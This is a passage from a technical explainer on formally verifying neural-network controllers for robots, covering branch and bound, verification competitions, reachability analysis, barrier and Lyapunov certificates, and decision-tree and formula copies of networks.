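The verifier closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. If h1 is off, z is at most 0, so h2 must be off too and the command is −0.5. If h1 is on, it equals z, and h2 can be either off or on. If h2 is off, z is at most 0.2 and the command is 5z − 0.5, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If h2 is on, the command is 5z − 5(z − 0.2) − 0.5 = 0.5. This last result is exact because the verifier keeps h1 − h2 as a formula, in which z cancels, instead of replacing each term with a range.

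The split on h2 was unnecessary. Once h1 is on, the relaxation gives z − 0.2 ≤ h2 ≤ 0.5z, and these bounds are enough to find the true range.

| Method | Bounds on the command (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Linear relaxation | −1.0 to 1.0 |
| Linear relaxation after splitting on h1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

This combination is called branch and bound. On a larger network, the verifier picks an undecided neuron, splits on it, computes bounds for both halves and discards any half whose bounds lie inside Y. It repeats this until no halves are left, which completes the proof, or until it finds a counterexample. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to settle the mode of all the others.

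A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs, which works well for controllers with few sensor readings. Cutting each range into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for two inputs and 100,000 for five. For a camera image, it gives too many boxes to check.

### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. The system consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs, 300 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 parameters. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The verifier proved it for 41 of the networks, taking about 110 hours in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

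They also found counterexamples to a related property in 35 networks, but on closer inspection judged the behaviour acceptable, which meant the specification was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may continue a turn even when the other aircraft is far away.

Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on shared queries and hardware of equal cost. Three solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, took less than three seconds for most. Part of the speedup comes from graphics processors, which can compute bounds for many cases at once.

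Over the whole regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Their university's older verifier, nnenum, solved 1,378. Writing a fast verifier now takes much less human labour, so it is more important to know whether its answers are right.

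### Why size alone does not set the difficulty

The competition included control-related networks and image networks up to half a million times larger. The table compares α,β-CROWN with PyRAT, which came third.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability (LSNC) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Safety of control tasks (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
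| Aircraft avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

PyRAT handled most queries about the largest network but could not prove a single property of the smallest. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any.

One reason is the width of the input set. A query about an image classifier usually concerns small changes to one picture, which leave many neurons in the same mode throughout. A query about a controller may cover a large part of everything the robot can encounter, which leaves more neurons undecided. Katz and colleagues measured this effect on one ACAS Xu network by testing whether its advice stayed the same near a fixed input. The proof took 6 seconds when each input could vary by 0.01, and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) when each could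 vary by 0.1.

The bounds must also be tighter when the true outputs come closer to the edge of Y. Interval arithmetic would have been enough for the braking controller if Y had been −2 to 2 m/s².

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its function. One set of queries in the competition came from ReluSplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it to compute the same function with more undecided neurons. Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify.

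The largest robot controllers are still hard to verify. The competition had no network with billions of parameters. It is also hard to write down X for a controller that works from camera images, because an engineer can list the possible distances to a worker but not every picture a camera could take of one.

### Whether to trust the verifier

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 94 penalties for NeuralSAT, which had come second a year earlier, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck. These figures overstate the number of false proofs because they include cases where a verifier failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of the penalties, 86 for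 NeuralSAT and 54 for nnenum, came from a single set of queries about classifying sentences, which suggests a repeated fault rather than many separate ones.

False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. The verifier ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The people who designed these queries had removed nearly all those with known counterexamples, and no verifier found any. A program that always answered "proved" would therefore have received full marks, so the scores don't show whether ACT's result is a real advance or a mistake. To catch such mistakes, the competition also included queries with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT received eight of its penalties on those queries, and α,β-CROWN received its only one.

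Even a verifier without bugs can prove something slightly different from what the robot computes, because computers round numbers. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 2.2 − 2.0 comes out as 0.20000000000000018. At 2.2 m and 1.0 m/s, if the braking controller's program calculates the input to h2 by first subtracting 0.2 from 2.2, that input is exactly zero and the command is 0.5000000000000009 m/s². The algebra above proves that the command never exceeds 0.5, but this program exceeds it. If the program subtracts in the other order, the command is exactly 0.5.

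An excess this small is harmless, but rounding errors can build up over many operations, and the robot's processor may round differently from the computer that ran the verifier. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because calculating with exact fractions is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when necessary, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

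The best remedy for bugs in verifiers would be a verifier that writes out a proof, listing every split and bound, for a small, separate program to check. An engineer would then have to trust only the checker. According to Ladner and colleagues, requiring such proofs is a long-term goal for the competition. In the meantime, engineers can run two verifiers and compare the answers, though this helps less if the two share code. SuperSimple, for instance, gets its bounds from the library that α,β-CROWN is built on.

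### Verifying learned navigation controllers

Verification has already exposed faults in robot controllers that looked reliable. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained controllers for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without a map. Each network received seven laser distance readings plus the direction and distance of the target, and chose between moving forward, turning left and turning right. It had two layers of 16 neurons and fewer than 500 parameters. The controllers were trained with REINFORCE, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or DDQN, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action. The researchers kept 260 controllers from each algorithm, 780 in total, that had succeeded in at least 96% of their training runs.

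They then checked six properties. For the three about single-step collisions, they checked whether the controller ever moves forward when there is an obstacle ahead, or slightly to the left or right, and room to turn. The other three were about endless turning on the spot, either by alternating between left and right or by turning in full circles. The table shows how many of the 260 controllers trained with each algorithm had a counterexample.

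| Fault | DDQN | REINFORCE | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision on the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision on the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating left and right | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Circling left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Circling right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Of the 780 controllers, 752 failed at least one collision property, and 778 failed at least one of the six properties. The other two were trained with PPO. The researchers reproduced some of the faults on a physical robot.

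These results are consistent with the high success rates in training, because a counterexample shows that a bad combination of readings exists but not how often the robot meets it. The queries allowed any readings within the stated ranges, including combinations that may be rare in real rooms. The researchers had good reason to include them, since a robot without a map can face almost any arrangement of obstacles.

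Amir and colleagues also used a gradient attack to search for collisions. The attack starts from an input and repeatedly changes it to bring the network closer to a wrong choice. It found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision faults that the verifier found, missing about a third.

The collision queries usually took seconds, but the queries about full circles took hours because the robot turns 30° at a time, so the verifier had to analyse 12 consecutive uses of the network. About a tenth of all queries exceeded the 12-hour limit, all of them about circles. The circle queries were tractable only because turning on the spot changes the laser readings in a simple way. Each reading moves to the neighbouring sensor, and only one is new. When a robot drives, all its readings change at once, and proving that it stays safe over many steps requires a model of its motion.

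### How much of the input set is unsafe

A yes-or-no query gives the same answer for a controller that fails on one input as for one that fails on half of its inputs. Quantitative verification measures the share of X that violates the specification. For example, the specification for the braking controller could be that the robot must not speed up anywhere in X. The robot speeds up when z exceeds 0.1, which is true for 28% of the combinations of distance and speed.

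A verifier can find upper and lower bounds on this share without knowing the exact formula. Suppose it divides the ranges of distance and speed into four equal parts each, giving 16 boxes. Ignoring single points at the corners, the robot speeds up throughout three boxes, never speeds up in ten, and speeds up in only part of the remaining three. The unsafe share is therefore between 3/16 (19%) and 6/16 (38%). Dividing the three mixed boxes into smaller ones brings these bounds closer together. The boxes also show where the controller fails, which helps an engineer decide what to retrain or which conditions to exclude from the operating domain. But computing an exact count is at least as hard as answering the original query, because the count would also show whether there are any unsafe cases.

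Random sampling takes much less computation. If 1,000 inputs drawn at random from X produce no violation, an engineer can be 95% confident that less than 0.3% of X is unsafe. The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network. NNV, another verifier in the 2026 competition, offers a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees for networks that are too large for its exact methods. SobolBox, a competitor that also relies on samples, declares a property proved when its samples reveal no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", and the tool received two penalties.

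Both the exact share and the estimate are calculated as if every input in X were equally likely. A robot reaches some states more often than others, so neither figure is the probability of an accident. For example, a controller might be wrong for only one input in a million and still steer the robot to that input at the end of every aisle.

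## Proving that the robot and its controller stay safe over time

A bad input can do harm only if the robot encounters it, which depends on the physics as well as the network. A specification for the closed loop therefore describes whole motions. "The robot never touches the worker" is a safety property, which a single moment of contact violates. Specifications can also include liveness properties, such as "the robot eventually reaches the shelf", which no finite recording can refute because the robot might still arrive later. Engineers can write both kinds of requirement exactly in signal temporal logic, which Manganaris and colleagues describe. This notation has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", and each can have a time limit.

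### Following a set of states around the loop

The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. Reachability analysis computes an over-approximation of this set, one control period at a time. A program bounds the commands that the network can issue anywhere in the starting set. It then computes where the equations of motion can take the robot under those commands and encloses these states in a simple shape, such as a box, which becomes the starting set for the next period. The program must also enclose the states between commands, because the robot could be in a safe state at each command and still hit an obstacle in between. If none of the shapes contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe for the whole time covered.

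The braking robot starts at a distance of 2.0 to 2.4 m and a speed v of 1.0 to 1.2 m/s. After 0.1 s its speed is v + 0.1a, and the range of this sum depends on how the program treats the command a.

| Treatment of the command | Speed after 0.1 s (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.95 to 1.15 |
| True range (−0.5 to 0.5), independent of speed | 0.95 to 1.25 |
| Interval bounds (−1.5 to 1.5), independent of speed | 0.85 to 1.35 |

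To reach 1.25 m/s, the robot would have to speed up while already moving at 1.2 m/s. No state in the set allows this, because at 1.2 m/s the gap is never more than two seconds' travel, so the robot brakes. A program that stores only separate ranges for speed and command loses the information that the command at 1.2 m/s is always to brake.

The error then grows because each enclosure is the input to the next calculation. After ten periods, or one second, the method in the second row gives a speed between 0.5 and 1.7 m/s. The true speed is between about 0.57 and 0.72 m/s, a narrower range than at the start, because the controller slows the fast robots more than the slow ones. Interval bounds are worse because a wider box also loosens the bounds on the network. In the second period they allow commands of about ±2.5 m/s², five times what the network can issue. The width of the speed range grows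 from 0.2 to 0.5 m/s in the first period and to 1.0 m/s in the second.

Better programs keep the connections between variables. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses Taylor models, which write each state variable as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval for the error. When the program adds or subtracts two of these formulas, shared terms cancel, much as they did in linear relaxation. Errors still accumulate in the interval over long periods. Another remedy is to split the starting set into smaller boxes, as with a single network, but dividing each of 12 variables into ten pieces would make a trillion boxes.

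Some papers use the word "reachability" for a more limited calculation. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained controllers for a wheeled robot and calculated bounds on the commands each could issue in a given state if the sensor readings were slightly wrong. They did not follow the resulting motion, so their figures measure how often the commands stay within safety margins, not whether the robot avoids a collision. The calculation still showed that a controller with a better average score can exceed the margins more often. One trained with an older method had the lowest average penalty for coming close to obstacles, 1.17 against 1.52 for the researchers' own, but its commands stayed within the margins in 97.4% of the states examined, compared with 99.1% for theirs.

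### Why no program can settle every case

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. The best-known example is whether a given computer program will ever stop. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) showed in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that reachability for neural controllers is also undecidable, by building a controller that runs a computer program.

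Schilling and Zimmermann used a two-counter machine, which has a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or jump to another line if the counter is zero. No method can decide for every such machine whether it stops. They constructed a ReLU network that takes the current line number and the two counters as inputs and outputs their values after the next instruction. The physics in this system only feeds the outputs back to the network as the next state. This closed loop reaches the final line exactly when the machine stops, so a program that solved reachability for every controller would also decide whether every two-counter machine stops, which is impossible. The construction needs only six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state.

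Some of the difficulty comes from the robot itself. Many robots are hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a foot striking the floor. Schilling and Zimmermann cite older proofs that reachability is undecidable for sufficiently complex physical systems even without a controller, so replacing the network with hand-written code would not make the general problem solvable. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) takes the usual approach of computing a sound approximation of the reachable states instead of the exact set.

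Because the problem is undecidable, no program can settle every case, but an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular robot is safe. The problem is also undecidable only when there is no time limit. If the physics is linear and the engineer asks only about the next 12 steps, a verifier can check 12 copies of a ReLU network, joined by the equations of motion, as one larger network. Most tools therefore prove safety for a few seconds, and return "unknown" when their bounds on the robot's possible states become too loose.

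### What reachability tools could prove in 2026

Researchers compare these tools each year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, a double pendulum and a drone (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The networks had at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The tools solved almost exactly the same problems as in 2025. The main change was speed. The tool JuliaReach, for example, cut the time for one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

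Results for the drone, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, depend heavily on the choice of tool. The drone starts within 0.4 m of a reference point along each axis, moving at up to 0.4 m/s along each, and has to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 m within five seconds. CORA, which encloses states in shapes with curved boundaries, proved that it does in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which extends the verifier α,β-CROWN to closed loops, had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds. JuliaReach could not prove it, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting range a hundredfold in each of six variables, to a trillionth of the original volume.

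The drone's network has about 9,300 parameters, roughly a thousandth of the number in Figure's balance network. It also issues only 50 commands in the five seconds, while Figure's would issue 5,000. More commands mean more rounds in which errors can grow. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this is why most tools have difficulty with the benchmark in which a cart balances a pole. Its controller issues 500 commands, one every 0.02 s for ten seconds. CORA could prove the specification only for a starting set with each range cut to 40% of its original width.

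No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, in which one spacecraft approaches another and must keep below a speed limit that drops as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

The speed is in metres per second and the distance in metres. The spacecraft starts 70 to 106 m from its target along each of two axes, with a velocity of up to 0.28 m/s along each, and must obey the limit for 40 seconds. Simulations looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, which is nonlinear, unlike the others. The starting set also makes the proof difficult. At its nearest corner the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest starting speed is 0.396 m/s, so an enclosure only slightly too large contains a violation. JuliaReach finished the proof in seven seconds after its developers halved the starting velocities.

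Only two of the 12 benchmark descriptions, those for docking and a navigation task, mention reinforcement learning. Many of the other networks were trained to copy a conventional controller. How a network was trained doesn't affect whether a proof about it is valid, but it can affect how hard the proof is. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the same tools could verify a controller of similar size trained by reinforcement learning.

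### Barrier functions

A safety proof that covers only five seconds of operation is not enough for a robot that works an eight-hour shift. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) makes the same point about cruise control, which should be safe however long the journey is. Certificate functions can extend a proof to unlimited time. They are functions of the state with properties that, once proved, imply that the closed loop of robot and controller is safe or settles at its goal.

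A barrier function B certifies that a robot stays safe. It is zero or positive in every starting state, negative in every unsafe state, and never falls below zero as the robot moves from a starting state, so the robot never becomes unsafe. To prove the last condition, the engineer only has to show that B cannot go from zero or above to below zero at any single moment, without following any motion from beginning to end.

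For the braking robot, a natural candidate is B = d − v². The robot needs v² metres to stop at its full braking of 0.5 m/s², so B is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. Suppose for now that the network updates its command continuously. The distance falls at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate a, which gives

dB/dt = −v − 2v·a = −v·(1 + 2a)

Under full braking, a is −0.5 and B stays constant, so B can become negative only if the robot is not braking fully when B reaches zero. When B is zero, d equals v². The network brakes fully whenever d is at most 2v, and v² ≤ 2v for all speeds up to 2 m/s. The robot is therefore braking fully when B reaches zero, and B stays at or above zero however long the robot drives. Something other than the network has to enforce the 2 m/s limit, because the network will drive the robot faster than that when the gap is large.

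The argument fails above this speed. At a speed of 2.1 m/s and a gap of 4.41 m, B is exactly zero, so only full braking would prevent a collision. But the robot would travel 4.2 m in two seconds at this speed, and because the gap is 0.21 m longer than that, the network commands an acceleration of +0.5 m/s².

The real controller holds each command for 0.1 s, which breaks the proof even below 2 m/s. At 1.95 m/s and 4.10 m, B is about 0.30 m and the network commands +0.5 m/s². By the time it computes its next command, the speed is 2.00 m/s, the distance is 3.90 m and B is −0.10 m, so the robot can no longer stop in time. The proof needs a margin. At high speeds, the worst case is a gap that exceeds two seconds' travel by 0.2 m, and B after the hold is then

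0.195 + 1.8v − v²

This is positive up to a speed of 1.90 m/s, so lowering the speed limit from 2.0 to 1.9 m/s restores the proof.

A worker who walks towards the robot is a more serious problem. If the worker walks at w metres per second, dB/dt gains the term −w, and B falls even under full braking. No speed limit would solve this for a worker walking at 1 m/s, because the robot starts braking when the gap is 2v metres and takes 2v seconds to stop, and in that time the worker alone covers the whole gap. If the robot were travelling at 1 m/s when it started braking, it would still be moving at about 0.4 m/s when they met.

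The proof for the standing worker combines a fact about physics with a fact about the network. Any controller is safe if it brakes fully whenever B reaches zero, and this network does so at speeds up to 2 m/s. Teuber and colleagues generalized this approach. An engineer first uses software for checking mathematical proofs to prove that every controller obeying certain rules is safe for all time. A separate query then checks whether the network obeys those rules, so no enclosure has to be carried through hundreds of control periods. The rules often contain terms like v², which most network verifiers cannot handle, so the researchers wrote a program that breaks these queries into linear ones. They used it to prove that an aircraft collision-avoidance controller is safe for unlimited time in some scenarios, and to map the counterexamples in others. However, someone still has to supply the rules,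 which is much easier for one car following another than for a robot hand folding laundry.

### Lyapunov functions and the search for certificates

A Lyapunov function V shows that the robot settles at its goal. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls along every motion. For example, the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction keeps falling until the pendulum hangs still.

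For most robots nobody can guess a suitable function, so researchers train a second neural network as one. A learner draws sample states and adjusts the network to reduce violations at those states. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, penalise the network for being nonzero at the goal, for being negative elsewhere, and for rising as the robot moves. A verifier then searches all states in the chosen range for counterexamples. The learner adds any counterexamples to its samples and trains again.

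If the verifier proves that there are no counterexamples, the function is a valid certificate, however it was trained. If the loop never ends, the controller's safety remains unknown, because either the controller is faulty or the learner has failed to find a valid function that exists.

The verifier's task is hard in the same sense as the queries about a single network. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a Lyapunov function made of ReLUs is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for proving that no counterexample exists. Their program divides the range of states into regions where V is linear. In each region, it checks that V is positive at the corners, which proves that V is positive throughout, and then uses the exact equations of motion to check that V falls.

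The program took 3,194 seconds to find a Lyapunov function and prove it valid for a two-joint arm whose controller had four layers of 64 neurons. The joint angles could vary by 22.5° either way. Two competing tools exceeded the one-hour limit, and another stopped with an error. The program took 77 seconds on a ten-variable model of an epidemic, which has no neural controller, so the number of variables alone is a poor guide to the difficulty.

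### A proof for spacecraft docking

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, used such a loop for the docking task that the ARCH-COMP tools could not solve. They first trained networks of different sizes and simulated each one 4,000 times. A network with two layers of 32 neurons docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of runs. A network with two layers of 64 neurons did both in every run, but the simulations could not prove that it always would.

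The proof combines both kinds of certificate in one function. Its value is at most 1 in every starting state and slightly more than 1 in every unsafe state. From any state outside the goal where the value is at most 1, the next step lowers it by at least a small fixed amount. The value therefore never reaches that of an unsafe state. Because the value has a lower bound, it also cannot keep falling forever, so the spacecraft must reach the goal.

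The learner adjusted the controller and the certificate together, so it could change behaviour that was hard to certify. Even so, a single certificate worked only for starting positions up to 3 m from the target along each axis. For larger areas, the researchers trained a chain of controllers, each bringing the spacecraft into the region where the next one's proof applies. Five controllers covered starting positions up to 11 m away along each axis, and the computation took about 5.7 hours.

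This proof and the unsolved benchmark share the same simplified orbital physics and the same speed limit, but differ in almost everything else.

| | Proof by Mandal and colleagues | ARCH-COMP benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2 layers of 20 ReLU neurons in each controller | 2 layers of 256 tanh neurons |
| Controller | Five, retrained with their certificates | One, fixed in advance |
| Start, along each axis | Up to 11 m from the target | 70 to 106 m from the target |
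| Duration | Unlimited | 40 seconds |
| Time between steps | Not covered | Covered |

A companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024), explains that the team cut the network's layers from 256 neurons to 20 and replaced the smooth tanh function with ReLU, both to keep verification manageable. It also reports that several reachability methods failed on the simplified task.

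Proving safety is therefore much easier for an engineer who can still change the controller than for an inspector who receives a finished one. The docking result shows that some controller for this task can be proved safe, but it does not help anyone certify the larger network.

### Finished controllers and larger systems

In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 45 controllers for a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a small aircraft moving in a vertical plane. Without changing the trained controllers, they then looked for an invariant set for each one, which is a set of states that the closed loop can never leave once inside. If this set contains no unsafe state, a robot that starts in it stays safe for all time.

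Invariant sets are hard to verify because they have irregular shapes, while verifiers work best with boxes. Song and colleagues trained an additional network to warp the state space so that an irregular set became a box. They then used α,β-CROWN to prove that the box was invariant. The method worked for all 45 controllers. An existing method, designed to adjust the controller while searching for an invariant set, found none when the researchers kept the controller fixed.

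For the pendulum and the cart, the proven sets had between 4% and 150% of the volume that experts had asked for. For the aircraft, they had only about 0.02%. Most of the aircraft's individual variables have ranges at least half as wide as requested, but the set is so thin and slanted that it fills less than 1% of the box defined by those ranges. An operator therefore cannot confirm that the aircraft is inside the proven set by checking each reading against its limits, and has to run the warping network on all six readings together.

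More computing power speeds up verification for systems of this size. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that it took less than a second to verify that a learned Lyapunov function decreases for a pendulum, but one to two hours for a drone moving in a vertical plane. Using a graphics processor reduced the drone's time to five to eight minutes.

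Shen and Chou computed reachable sets for systems with up to 72 dimensions, far more than the 12 variables of the ARCH-COMP drone. They ran the calculation on a graphics processor and trained the networks to keep the enclosures small. Their program is fast enough to use while a robot plans, and they demonstrated it on a real robot that pushes a T-shaped object. But it covers only the next few moves, and for tasks such as pushing, the predictions come from a network that learned the physics from data. The enclosure is sound for that network's predictions but may not contain the real object's motion.

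### What no proof covers

These theorems are about equations that a person wrote or a network learned, and small changes to the equations can reverse the result. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a required range of angles when the controller holds each command for 0.05 s. A fourth tool, immrax, which models the command as changing continuously, found a violation.

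The drone-stability queries in the competition for neural network verifiers depend even more heavily on the model. Ladner and colleagues describe how a small ReLU network, trained to imitate the drone's physics, replaces the equations of motion so that the verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. But the proof applies to a real drone only if someone also proves how far the network's predictions can differ from the drone's actual motion.

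Engineers can make a proof hold despite errors up to a known size by assuming the worst case. If a wet floor might halve the braking force, the robot needs 2v² metres to stop, and a suitable barrier function is d − 2v². With continuous control, the same argument as before then works for speeds up to 1 m/s instead of 2 m/s, and the robot has to keep to the lower limit even when the floor is dry. Engineers still have to confirm by measurement that no floor in the building is worse than they assumed.

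Cameras are harder to include. In the proofs described here, the controller receives a short list of numbers, such as distances and speeds, and the proofs can allow for a small error in each. Nobody can list the possible images of a worker. If the system fails to detect a worker, the calculation leaves that worker out, and an allowance for small errors in distance doesn't cover this.

Equations of motion cannot predict what people will do either. A proof can assume a maximum walking speed, but a worker may also stumble, reach across the robot's path or push a trolley into it. A patient who grips a care robot's arm changes the forces on every joint. If an engineer allowed for everything a person might do, the robot could often be proved safe only if it stood still, so the assumptions have to exclude some behaviour that is possible but unlikely. Choosing what to exclude requires a judgement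 about acceptable risk that cannot be left to a verifier.

Even with a perfect model, a proof would not cover hazards that nobody had specified. The docking proof covers speed and arrival, but its model has no variable for the spacecraft's orientation, so it cannot rule out docking sideways. Similarly, the braking robot could keep d − v² at or above zero and stop before hitting one worker, while a box slides off its tray onto another.

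## Controllers designed to be read or verified

Mandal and colleagues proved the docking controller safe partly by changing it until the proof succeeded. Engineers who are still free to change a controller can also try to make it readable to people.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that trying to explain black boxes instead of building interpretable models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. An explanation is a second, simpler model of the network. If it agreed with the network everywhere, it could replace the network. Otherwise, it is wrong about some of the network's decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It recommends always trying to build an interpretable model that is just as accurate, which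 it says most people never do.

Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, where a model usually makes one prediction at a time. Whether the argument applies to robots depends on how much worse a readable controller performs.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of questions, each comparing one reading with a threshold, that ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a popular method that trains a network first and then copies it into a tree:

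1. The network controls the simulated robot while the program records the states it visits.
2. The program labels each recorded state with the action the network would choose there.
3. It draws a training set from these records, favouring states where a mistake would be costly.
4. A standard algorithm called CART fits a tree to the training set.
5. The new tree controls the robot, the program adds the states it visits to the records, and the process repeats from step 2.
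6. After a fixed number of rounds, the program keeps the tree that performed best.

Letting the tree control the robot is important because an imperfect copy gets into situations that the network would have avoided, and the tree has to learn what to do there. *MAVIPER* (2022) gives the weight that VIPER uses in step 3 as

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the future reward the network expects from state s, and min Q(s, a) is what it would expect after the worst possible action. When the braking robot is 20 m from the worker, a tenth of a second of the wrong command makes almost no difference, so the weight is near zero. Close to the worker the weight is large, and the tree spends most of its questions there.

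A tree is convenient to verify because it divides the state space into boxes with one action in each, so a verifier has no undecided neurons to split on. But it is not always easy to read. The braking controller's rule is roughly "brake if d is less than 2v + 0.1", which is a sloping line on a graph of distance against speed. A tree that tests one reading at a time has to approximate that line with a staircase. With steps of 0.1 m/s up to 2 m/s, it needs 39 comparisons and may still brake 0.2 m too early. If somebody supplies d − 2v as an input, the tree needs only one comparison.

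Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report that extracted decision trees are often still too complex to understand. Their program tests each simplification by rerunning the controller and measuring the effect on reward, and it records the edits so that an engineer can audit them. In simulated control tasks, the trees became simpler and kept performing well, but the researchers measured interpretability only by proxies.

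*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree trained to copy a network performs poorly if no tree approximates that network well, even though another tree might do the task well using a different strategy. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees, which are made by copying, are not the best available for their size. Searching for the best tree directly avoids this problem, but *SPOT* (2025) explains that the number of possible trees grows too fast with depth to try them all.

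### Copying a network into a formula

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, copied networks into short formulas. They trained a network to swing a pendulum up and balance it, then ran an evolutionary search for formulas that gave similar commands. The copy alone was very poor, with an average score of −1,061, where 0 is perfect. After the researchers had tuned its constants in the simulator, one formula scored −165, close to the network's −149:

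a = ((−10.59·ω − 42.47·sin θ)·cos θ + 1.2·sin θ) / 5.06

Here a is the torque, θ is the angle from upright and ω is the turning speed.

The next test used a slightly different simulator. In training, the simulator calculated the new speed at each step and used it to update the angle. In this test, it used the old speed. The table gives the average scores with time steps of 0.05 s.

| Controller | Training simulator | Changed simulator |
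|---|---|---|
| Original network | −149 | −138 |
| Copy with 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Formula above | −165 | −659 |
| Formula from earlier research | −150 | −703 |

Cyranka and colleagues traced the poor scores to endless oscillations. Using interval arithmetic on a computer, they proved that the pendulum swings forever and never balances from some starting states. One formula oscillates even in its training simulator. The formula from earlier research also oscillates with time steps of 0.001 s, which follow the real physics much more closely, so a coarse simulation is not the only cause.

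The networks had faults too. The researchers proved that the network for balancing a pole on a cart can settle into a small but endless oscillation. A formula for the same task kept the pole almost upright while the cart moved away faster and faster.

Reading a formula does not necessarily reveal such a fault. The formula from earlier research divides by cos θ, which is zero when the pendulum is horizontal. Cyranka and colleagues built formulas without that division, the apparent cause of the oscillation, but these also oscillated. The formulas were still easier to analyse than the cart's network. The researchers could prove how badly the formulas scored on particular runs, but the intervals became too wide to do this for the network.

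Cyranka and colleagues suggest that controllers become more robust as they gain parameters. Their study covers only two small systems, which is weak evidence for a general rule, and nobody had trained these formulas to tolerate a change of simulator. But the study does show that a formula that matches a network's average score is not necessarily as good a controller.

### Training on sets of states

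Engineers can also keep the network and train it to be easier to verify. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this by updating the network on sets of states instead of single points. At each step, the program surrounds the robot's state with a box containing everything the sensors might report, given a maximum error ε. It passes the box through the network to get an over-approximation of the possible commands, and the robot carries out the command c at the centre. For a robot with one motor, training then maximises

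Q(s, c) − (η/ε)·ln(w)

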